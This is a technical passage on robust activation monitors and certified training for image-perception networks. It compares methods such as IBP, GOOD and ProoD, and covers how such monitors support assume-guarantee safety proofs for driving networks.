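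One is TAPS, described in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). It cuts the network in two, uses IBP for the first part and trains the second with an adversarial attack. If the cut were at the monitored layer, the IBP box for a training input would be the same one that a robust monitor stores for it. The attack would then search this box for feature vectors that the rest of the network misclassifies. Training on them might also reduce the confident errors that Cheng and colleagues found in empty corners.

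The other comes from De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. A "teacher" network, trained on attacked images, supplies a target value $t_j$ for each neuron in the layer before the output. De Palma then bounds how far a perturbed input can push the new network's values from these targets:

$$D = \sum_j \max\{(l_j - t_j)^2,\ (u_j - t_j)^2\}.$$

Both ends of every interval lie within $\sqrt{D}$ of the target, so no interval is wider than $2\sqrt{D}$. Lowering $D$ therefore narrows the intervals that a monitor on this layer would store. The same formula would suit the outputs of a network that isn't a classifier, such as Cheng's waypoint network, with the correct waypoints as targets.

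In practice, De Palma softens this term by replacing each interval end with a mixture of the end and the value under attack. If the end has a weight of 0.01, an end 100 units from the attacked value counts as one unit away, so the interval can stay wide. Many recent methods give IBP a small weight because this improves accuracy. As Melis and colleagues lowered this weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy kept rising, while the share of images they could prove robust rose at first and then collapsed.

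Those proofs rely on a tool that can spend up to 1,000 seconds per image splitting hard cases, which is too slow for a monitor. The best recent classifiers may therefore be worse for monitoring than networks trained with plain IBP. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), recommends that the field return to networks that take little compute to verify, which would also help monitors.

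A network's architecture can make bound propagation unnecessary. In SortNet, changing every input by at most $\Delta$ changes every neuron's value by at most $\Delta$. Widening a plain monitor's intervals by $\Delta$ at each end therefore gives the full guarantee of Lemma 1. This buffer may be larger than necessary, because many neurons change by less than $\Delta$.

### The price in accuracy

Melis and colleagues compare their method, AD-CERT, with plain IBP on a seven-layer convolutional network. The table also gives the accuracy of the same architecture trained on attacked images without bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every change within the radius.

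| Data set and radius | Accuracy, attacks only | Accuracy, IBP | Accuracy, AD-CERT | Certified, IBP | Certified, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.87% | 99.25% | 98.26% | 98.53% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.54% | 98.85% | 93.80% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 67.49% | 79.21% | 55.99% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 48.51% | 53.69% | 35.28% | 35.84% |
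| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 26.77% | 40.06% | 19.82% | 28.19% |

The full loss of accuracy is larger than the table shows, because training on attacks already lowers accuracy. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which had a different architecture, reached 93.81%. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, IBP training at a radius of 1/255 lowered the accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network from 51% to 16%. De Palma reached 28.6% on images of that size in 2026.

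Even these figures are probably optimistic because, according to Kaulen and colleagues, researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse. They also searched 300 configurations for each method and found that the 2018 version of IBP, when well tuned, remains competitive at larger radii. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, newer methods have brought only marginal gains.

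Losing under one percentage point of accuracy on digits might be acceptable for a better monitor, but nobody would accept a perception network that is wrong on half of its camera images so that its monitor can detect more. A monitor needs tight bounds only between the perturbed layer and the monitored one, so training only that part of the network against bounds might reduce accuracy less. The accuracies above don't show how much less, since they all come from perturbations of the pixels.

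### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs may move together

Narrow intervals help a monitor only if unfamiliar inputs still land outside them. Halving every value at the monitored layer would halve both the width of the intervals and the distance to unfamiliar inputs, so the monitor would flag the same inputs as before. Detection power depends on how far a permitted perturbation moves the features of a familiar input, relative to how far away the features of an unfamiliar input lie.

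Certified training improves this ratio for differences between the known classes, because the loss depends on them. The loss doesn't reward preserving other differences. A feature that doesn't help distinguish the classes only widens the score intervals, so removing its influence lowers the loss.

If the class depends only on $x_1$ in the variant network at the start of this section, training might reduce the weight connecting $h_2$ to $m_1$ from 2 to 0. This would move the feature vector of the input $(0.6, 0.9)$ from $(1.9, 0.3)$, which is far outside the robust box around $a$, to $(0.1, 0.3)$, the same as that of $a$. Even a plain monitor would then accept the input.

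The low accuracies are indirect evidence that this happens. An IBP network that misclassifies half of CIFAR-10 often fails to separate even the classes it was trained on, so it may well do worse on objects it has never seen. But accuracy depends on the whole network, and a hidden layer can keep differences that the last layer does not use.

### GOOD: low confidence around unfamiliar inputs

The loss can also include unfamiliar inputs directly. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) do this with GOOD, a training method introduced in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. GOOD uses no separate monitor. Low network confidence, meaning a low probability for the most likely class, marks an input as unfamiliar.

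Each training batch contains 128 familiar images, which the network learns to classify as usual, and 128 images from a large collection of other pictures. Around each of the other pictures, IBP computes an upper bound on every difference between two class scores. If no difference can exceed $s$ within the chosen radius, then with $K$ classes the confidence there is at most

$$\frac{e^{s}}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $s = 0.5$, that is 16%. Training pushes $s$ towards zero, where all the classes are equally likely.

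Some of the images used as unfamiliar examples inevitably resemble the familiar classes, and forcing low confidence around those also lowers confidence on familiar images. A variant therefore applies the bound only to the easiest unfamiliar examples in each batch. For the rest, it forces low confidence only on the image itself, not in a region around it. GOOD-80, for example, applies the bound to the easiest 80%.

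The results below are for data sets that the networks never saw in training. AUROC is computed by ranking the images by confidence, and the guaranteed AUROC uses the proven maximum confidence around each unfamiliar image.

| Familiar data and radius | Version | Accuracy (plain network) | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | GOOD-100 | 98.7% (99.4%) | Clothing | 100.0% | 78.0% |
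| Digits, 0.3 | GOOD-100 | 98.7% (99.4%) | Letters | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| House numbers, 0.03 | GOOD-100 | 96.3% (95.5%) | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | GOOD-80 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | GOOD-100 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.2% |

A guaranteed AUROC below 50% can still be an improvement, because it is calculated with every unfamiliar image at its worst case and the familiar images unchanged. On the plain CIFAR-10 network, attacks on CIFAR-100 images lowered the AUROC to 13%. The guaranteed 3.3% for letters may be too pessimistic, since the best attack lowered the AUROC only to 53.8% and the true worst case lies between the two figures.

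GOOD barely reduces classification accuracy because it applies the bounds around unfamiliar images, which the network doesn't need to classify. Its accuracy on house numbers is 96.3%, compared with 85.2% for IBP training, which applied the bounds around familiar images at a radius of 0.01, a third of GOOD's.

GOOD also provides mixed evidence on whether training brings familiar and unfamiliar inputs closer together. Plain training separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 88.0%, and GOOD-100 raised this to 99.0% without training on any letters. So interval training doesn't always make the two harder to distinguish, at least when the loss includes unfamiliar examples and confidence is used to tell them apart.

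But Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that around an unfamiliar input, every neuron in some layer may be switched off. If this happens in the monitored layer, the feature vector is all zeros. A single min-max box accepts this vector if each neuron was off for at least one training input. A pattern monitor would raise a warning unless it had stored the all-zero word. A network can therefore separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones well at its output but poorly at the layer that an activation monitor watches.

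### ProoD: a separate certified detector

IBP becomes looser with depth, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) avoid this limit in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Their system, ProoD, leaves classification to an ordinary deep network and adds a small five-layer network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the input is familiar. The final probability of class $y$ is

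$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,c(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K},$$

where $c(y \mid x)$ is the deep network's own estimate. Since $c$ is never above 1, the final confidence can't exceed $q + (1-q)/K$, whatever the deep network does. If $q$ stays below 0.1 throughout the ball around an unfamiliar image, the confidence with ten classes stays below 19%. Only the small network needs bounds, and IBP training applies only to its unfamiliar examples.

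At a radius of 0.01, ProoD gave these results:

| Familiar data | Accuracy (plain network) | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99% (95.01%) | House numbers | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.16% (77.38%) | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 97.25% (96.34%) | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 97.25% (96.34%) | Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% |

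Accuracy and ordinary detection are as good as without the guarantee. The guarantee is weaker than the small network's alone, which reached 65.6% for house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The small network too readily treats ordinary familiar images as unfamiliar, so Meinke and colleagues shift its estimates upward. This protects ordinary detection but loosens the bound.

The bounds are tight. On every unfamiliar data set, attacks lowered the AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value, so a more elaborate method than IBP would barely improve the guarantee. This is good news for monitors because it shows that IBP training can give tight bounds on ImageNet-sized photographs, at least for a shallow network with a single output.

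A car, however, needs a fixed alarm threshold, and the guarantee is of little use with one. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then checked how many perturbed unfamiliar images each method provably catches. The number was too low to be useful for every method they tested, including ProoD.

A robust monitor could split the work between two networks as ProoD does, although Meinke and colleagues don't discuss this. One would train a small side network with IBP and build the monitor on its layers, without changing the perception network's accuracy. But the monitor would no longer detect when the perception network processes a familiar-looking image in an unfamiliar way.

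### Guaranteed silence and guaranteed suspicion

A robust monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm near the training inputs, while GOOD and ProoD guarantee low confidence near particular unfamiliar inputs. Besides the training data, which is all the robust monitor needs, GOOD and ProoD require a large set of unfamiliar examples, and how well they detect new kinds of images depends on how well that set represents them. Both can compute an upper bound on confidence for any new image, but there is no guarantee in advance that the bound will be low.

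Running the robust monitor and ProoD side by side preserves only one of their guarantees. If the system warns whenever either component does, the suspicion guarantee holds, but ProoD may raise a false alarm right next to a training image. If it warns only when both do, the silence guarantee holds, but the robust monitor may suppress a warning that ProoD guaranteed.

Suppose a monitor must accept every image within a pixel-space distance $\Delta$ of a training image and warn on every image within $\varepsilon$ of an unfamiliar one. A single monitor can't guarantee both if an unfamiliar image lies within $\Delta + \varepsilon$ of a training image, because some image between them falls within both radii and the monitor would have to both accept it and warn on it.

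This should rarely happen with $\Delta = 0.031$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, because Yang and colleagues measured distances of at least 0.098 between CIFAR-10 test images and training images. But the two promises aren't enough. A monitor that warned on everything more than 0.031 from the training data would satisfy both, yet at those distances it would raise a false alarm on practically every new familiar image. A useful monitor must also recognise new familiar images that lie far from every training image.

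### When robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing a manipulated image is not much easier than classifying it correctly, although many detectors are built on the hope that it is easier. A detector here is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on a familiar image $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either answers correctly or refuses.

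One can turn such a detector into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose the classifier receives $x'$, a version of $x$ changed by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector answers on $x'$, the classifier gives the same answer. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one on which the detector answers, and gives that answer.

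The search always succeeds, because $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the detector returns an answer for it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so the detector's answer there must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The construction is useful as a plausibility check but not as a practical classifier, because the search is usually intractable for a deep network. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. A very robust detector would therefore amount to a breakthrough in robust classification.

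The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a breakthrough. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% at that distance. Stronger attacks later broke several of these detectors. Certified results fit the theorem much better, since a detector reached 37% at 8/255 and a classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

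A robust monitor's guarantee doesn't imply a breakthrough of this kind. Suppose we count each warning as a refusal to answer. The monitor never warns within $\Delta$ of a training input, so in that region the network and monitor together give the same answers as the network alone. If a small change to the input fools the network there, the combination isn't robust in Tramèr's sense, and his construction yields nothing better than the original network.

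Stronger guarantees would be harder to provide. A monitor that guaranteed a warning on every perturbed image the network misclassifies, while staying silent on unperturbed images, would fully meet Tramèr's definition. One that guaranteed silence around familiar inputs and warnings around unfamiliar ones would be a robust two-class classifier, with the same difficulties as any other robust classifier. ProoD avoids most of these difficulties because it guarantees nothing around familiar inputs.

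Lemma 1 conflicts with detecting attacks. A robust monitor must accept every image within $\Delta$ of a training input, including those the network misclassifies, while a detector that is robust on that input must reject the misclassified ones. The conflict disappears only where the network classifies every image within $\Delta$ correctly. Certified training aims for this, but at a radius of 8/255 the best ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues provably achieves it for only 36% of CIFAR-10 test images.

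## What does the enlarged set do to a safety proof that relies on the monitor?

Engineers can use an activation monitor's acceptance region as an assumption in a proof that the network never gives certain dangerous outputs. The proof then applies whenever the monitor raises no warning. Bound propagation enlarges the acceptance region, so the proof has to hold for more feature vectors.

### Splitting the network at the monitored layer

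Proving a property of a whole perception network is difficult for two reasons. First, the network takes images with up to millions of pixels and has too many layers for today's verifiers. Second, nobody can write a condition such as "the road bends sharply to the right" as constraints on pixel values. Cheng and colleagues (2019) avoid both problems by analysing only the layers after the monitored one.

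Let $S$ be a set of feature vectors at layer $k$. A solver proves that the layers after layer $k$ map no vector in $S$ to an unsafe output, and during operation the monitor checks that the current feature vector lies in $S$. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) give the basic rule in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*: if one part of a system is safe whenever an assumption holds, and the other part always satisfies that assumption, the whole system is safe. Here the assumption is that the feature vector lies in $S$. Nobody proves that the camera and the early layers always satisfy it, so the monitor has to check for violations.

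To express the condition about the road, Cheng and colleagues train a small second network $h$, the input property characterizer. It reads the same feature vector and returns 1 if the road bends to the right. The solver then looks for a vector $v$ with

$$v \in S, \qquad h(v) = 1, \qquad T(v) \text{ unsafe}.$$

If there is none, the network is safe on every right-hand bend that $h$ recognises and the monitor accepts. But the proof doesn't cover right-hand bends that $h$ misses. If these make up a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\gamma$. For some conditions no usable characterizer exists. When Cheng and colleagues tried to detect traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because layers near the output discard information that the network's task doesn't need.

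Some properties don't require a characterizer because their conditions can be written as ordinary constraints on the inputs. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a network that picks the car to follow from a list of up to ten detected vehicles. The network must never pick an empty place in the list, and "places 9 and 10 are empty" is such a constraint.

### The Audi network

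Cheng and colleagues build $S$ from the training data and accept that the proof is then conditional on the monitor. They do this because bounds over all possible images let in counterexamples such as images without texture. Exact bounds would not remove these counterexamples, since a textureless image is a possible input to the network even if no camera on a road would record it.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a network that Audi had developed as a standby system. The network computes the next waypoint and the car's orientation from camera images. Its training data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in different lanes and weather. The layers near the output used only ReLU and batch normalisation, which let the researchers translate the question exactly into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

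They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and they suspect that the main reason lies in the network itself. It makes sense that the second property is harder to prove, because steering straight is close to the right answer for a gentle bend, so the proof has much less room for imprecision than when it rules out a gross error like steering far left.

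Storing only the lowest and highest value of each neuron was often not enough for a meaningful proof. These ranges ignore which values occur together, so they allow combinations that no real image produces, and a single such combination can make the proof fail. In some cases, Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer. For forty neurons, this adds 39 intervals to the monitor, which take very little computation to check.

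These difficulties arose with a set built from recorded values. A robust monitor would have to prove the same properties on a larger one.

### What the enlargement gains and risks

If the proof succeeds on the larger set, it covers more situations, and the monitor raises fewer alarms. If the proof also needs no characterizer, Lemma 1 implies that no input within $\Delta$ of a training input can produce the excluded output, whether or not a monitor is running. One proof about $S$ then replaces a separate robustness proof for each training input.

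Enlarging the set can make the proof fail. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) points out that a proof for a large set covers all its subsets, but that enlarging the set also increases the over-approximation. Cheng cites the use of monitors in assume-guarantee proofs but doesn't examine how robust construction affects those proofs.

Suppose the small network from the earlier sections has output $y = m_1 - m_2$, and an output of 0.8 or more is unsafe. The only training input is $a = (0.6, 0.2)$, and the radius is 0.1.

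| Monitor | Stored interval for $m_1$ | Stored interval for $m_2$ | Largest $y$ in the box | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 only | 0.3 only | 0.2 | succeeds |
| Robust, zonotope | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.5] | 0.6 | succeeds |
| Robust, IBP | [0.1, 0.9] | [−0.1, 0.7] | 1.0 | fails |

No permitted perturbation of $a$ produces an output above 0.6. Substituting the formulas for $m_1$ and $m_2$ gives $y = 1 - 2h_2$, and $h_2$ is at least 0.2 throughout the perturbation box. The IBP proof fails because of the corner $(0.9, -0.1)$, which no permitted perturbation can reach.

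That corner is still dangerous, because the input $(0.4, 0.4)$, which is 0.2 away from $a$, has exactly this feature vector. The IBP monitor would accept this input without a warning while the network returned 1.0. In this case, the failed proof shows that the monitor is too permissive.

Storing the difference between the two neurons repairs the IBP monitor. Subtracting one stored interval from the other would be useless, since it gives $[-0.6, 1.0]$. But we can combine the weights first, which gives $1 - 2h_2$, and then apply IBP. With $h_2$ in $[0.2, 0.6]$, the difference lies in $[-0.2, 0.6]$. A monitor that also checks this interval keeps the guarantee of Lemma 1 and excludes the bad corner, so the proof succeeds. (The example is kind to the method, because the difference happens to be the output itself.)

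The same trick works for any monitored layer, but each difference requires one more weighted sum. If the layer ends in ReLU and the difference before ReLU lies in $[l, u]$, the difference after ReLU lies in $[\min(0,l), \max(0,u)]$, because ReLU can shrink the gap between two values but never widen or reverse it.

### When an old proof still covers a larger set

A proof made for a plain monitor may still be useful after the monitored set is enlarged. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) study what happens to such a proof when engineers enlarge the set to include new images that a car encounters. Their results apply equally when bound propagation enlarges the set.

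The old proof showed that every value in some set at a later layer is safe. If the enlarged input set still leads only to values in that later set, the rest of the proof carries over. In the paper's example, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and interval bounds limit a neuron two layers later to at most 12. Raising the upper end of both input ranges to 1.1 raises the interval bound to 12.4, so the old proof no longer seems to apply. But an exact calculation for the two layers gives a true maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still covers the larger set, and the solver only has to analyse those two layers.

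Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track using a waypoint network. They cut the network after its convolutional layers, recorded the lowest and highest values there, and added a buffer to form a box. They enlarged the box whenever an image from the track produced values outside it. The safety properties still held in all four test cases, and checking the enlarged box took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original proof time.

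This is encouraging for robust monitors because it shows that a safety proof can still hold after the monitor's boxes grow. But the enlargements came from a handful of new recordings, and Cheng and Yan don't report how much the boxes grew. Worst-case bounds around every training image could easily enlarge them more.

Cheng and Yan use a Lipschitz constant $\ell$ for a rough check without a solver. The output changes by at most $\ell$ times the change in the input. If every vector in the enlarged set is within $\kappa$ of the old set, the range of outputs grows by at most $\ell\kappa$ at each end. In the small network, moving both monitored values by at most $\kappa$ changes $y$ by at most $2\kappa$. The plain monitor's output of 0.2 is 0.6 below the limit, so the box may grow by anything less than 0.3 on each side.

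### Finding the largest radius

The box around $a$ grows by $2\Delta$ on each side with zonotopes and by $4\Delta$ with IBP. The largest output in the box is therefore $0.2 + 4\Delta$ with zonotopes and $0.2 + 8\Delta$ with IBP. The proof holds for any radius below 0.15 with zonotopes, but only below 0.075 with IBP.

No choice of bounds can raise the limit of 0.15, because at that radius the permitted input $(0.45, 0.35)$ gives an output of exactly 0.8, which makes the property false. Between 0.075 and 0.15, the property is true, and the proof fails only because IBP's bounds are too loose.

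This suggests choosing the largest $\Delta$ at which the proof still holds, and refining the bounds before reducing $\Delta$. Better bounds take more computation, but only while the engineer builds the monitor, whereas a smaller $\Delta$ weakens the guarantee and may bring back false alarms for as long as the car is in use.

With IBP, a larger radius never gives a smaller box, so the engineer can use binary search, trying a radius and halving the remaining range according to whether the proof succeeds. Reusing parts of earlier proofs should reduce the computation each attempt needs.

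When a proof attempt fails, the solver may return a feature vector in $S$ with an unsafe output. The engineer can then use a directed search for a permitted perturbation of a training input that also produces an unsafe output. If the search finds one, better bounds can't help, and the engineer must choose a smaller radius or a different network. If it finds none, the failure may come from an unreachable part of the box, which tighter bounds, stored differences or separate boxes could remove.

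Separate boxes require one proof each, but each proof covers a smaller set. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for proofs about a vision system's behaviour over time. A wide range of starting states produces a wide range of images and often leaves the proof undecided, while splitting that range into many small ones increases the total computation.

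Sometimes even the plain monitor can't support a proof. If the training data included $(0.4, 0.4)$, whose output is 1.0, every monitor built from the data would have to accept an unsafe case.

### What a missed detection then costs

A successful proof applies to every input the monitor accepts, including those it should have flagged. For example, the proof succeeds for the IBP monitor with a radius of 0.07, which accepts $(0.47, 0.33)$, a point 0.13 away from $a$. If this input lies outside the intended operating conditions, accepting it is a missed detection, but the output of 0.72 is still safe.

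The detection power lost by enlarging the set therefore matters less for the particular error that the proof excludes. Suppose the Audi network receives an image of an unfamiliar, snow-covered road that bends to the right, and the monitor raises no warning. If the characterizer recognises the bend, the network can't suggest steering far left, but it may still suggest steering straight ahead, which the proof does not exclude. The characterizer is also least reliable on unfamiliar images, where a missed detection is most likely to matter.

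The system could check for the dangerous output in operation. The car could run the characterizer alongside the main network and raise an alarm if the characterizer detects a right-hand bend while the main network's output would steer far left. Păsăreanu and colleagues develop monitors of this kind, which don't need a set of familiar feature vectors. They use models of the controller and the vehicle to compute the weakest assumption, which allows every sequence of network outputs that keeps the system safe and no others. They demonstrate this on an aircraft that must stay on a taxiway.

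The proof has the advantage of showing, before the car is on the road, that the dangerous output can't occur unless the activation monitor raises an alarm. An output check detects that output only when the network produces it, which may be enough for a system with a safe fallback.

### Proofs about activation patterns

The same method works less well with a pattern monitor, because a bit that is on puts no upper limit on the neuron's value. In the small network, the plain pattern monitor built from $a$ stores only the pattern 11. The input $(0.5, 0.5)$ also has this pattern, and its output is 1.0, so the proof fails even before bound propagation adds any patterns.

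Patterns that span several layers restrict the inputs much more. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) compute one such pattern for each digit. A neuron's bit is fixed if at least a share $\delta$ of the digit's training images agree on it, and is otherwise free, like an undecided bit in a robust monitor. They then use a verifier to try to prove that every input with this pattern receives the right label.

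With $\delta = 0.99$, the proof succeeded for the digit 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%, and no test images of other digits. Proofs about small neighbourhoods of training images covered none of the test images. With $\delta = 1$, more bits are free and the pattern covers 1,124 images of the digit, but it is too permissive for the proof to succeed. Even within a distance of 0.2 from one example image, the verifier could rule out confusion with only two of the nine other digits.

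Patterns involve the same trade-off as boxes. Each undecided bit enlarges the set, which can make the proof harder but never easier. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) handle this trade-off with a procedure much like the search for the largest radius. They free one neuron at a time, keep the change if the verifier still succeeds, and undo it otherwise. For the digit 0, this reduced the number of fixed neurons from 751 to 480 and raised the share of test images covered from 71.5% to 98.8%, using 751 calls to the verifier. A version that frees random groups of neurons needed 33 calls and covered 93.0% of the test images.

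An engineer could use this procedure to find which undecided bits in a robust pattern monitor a proof can tolerate. If the proof needs a bit that bound propagation leaves undecided, the engineer would tighten the bounds on that neuron first. The procedure depends on a verifier that can handle the network. For the image classifier VGG-19, Geng and colleagues could only estimate which neurons matter, because they could not obtain a proof. They also warn that treating all positive values alike may be too coarse for some properties, in which case several ranges per neuron could help.
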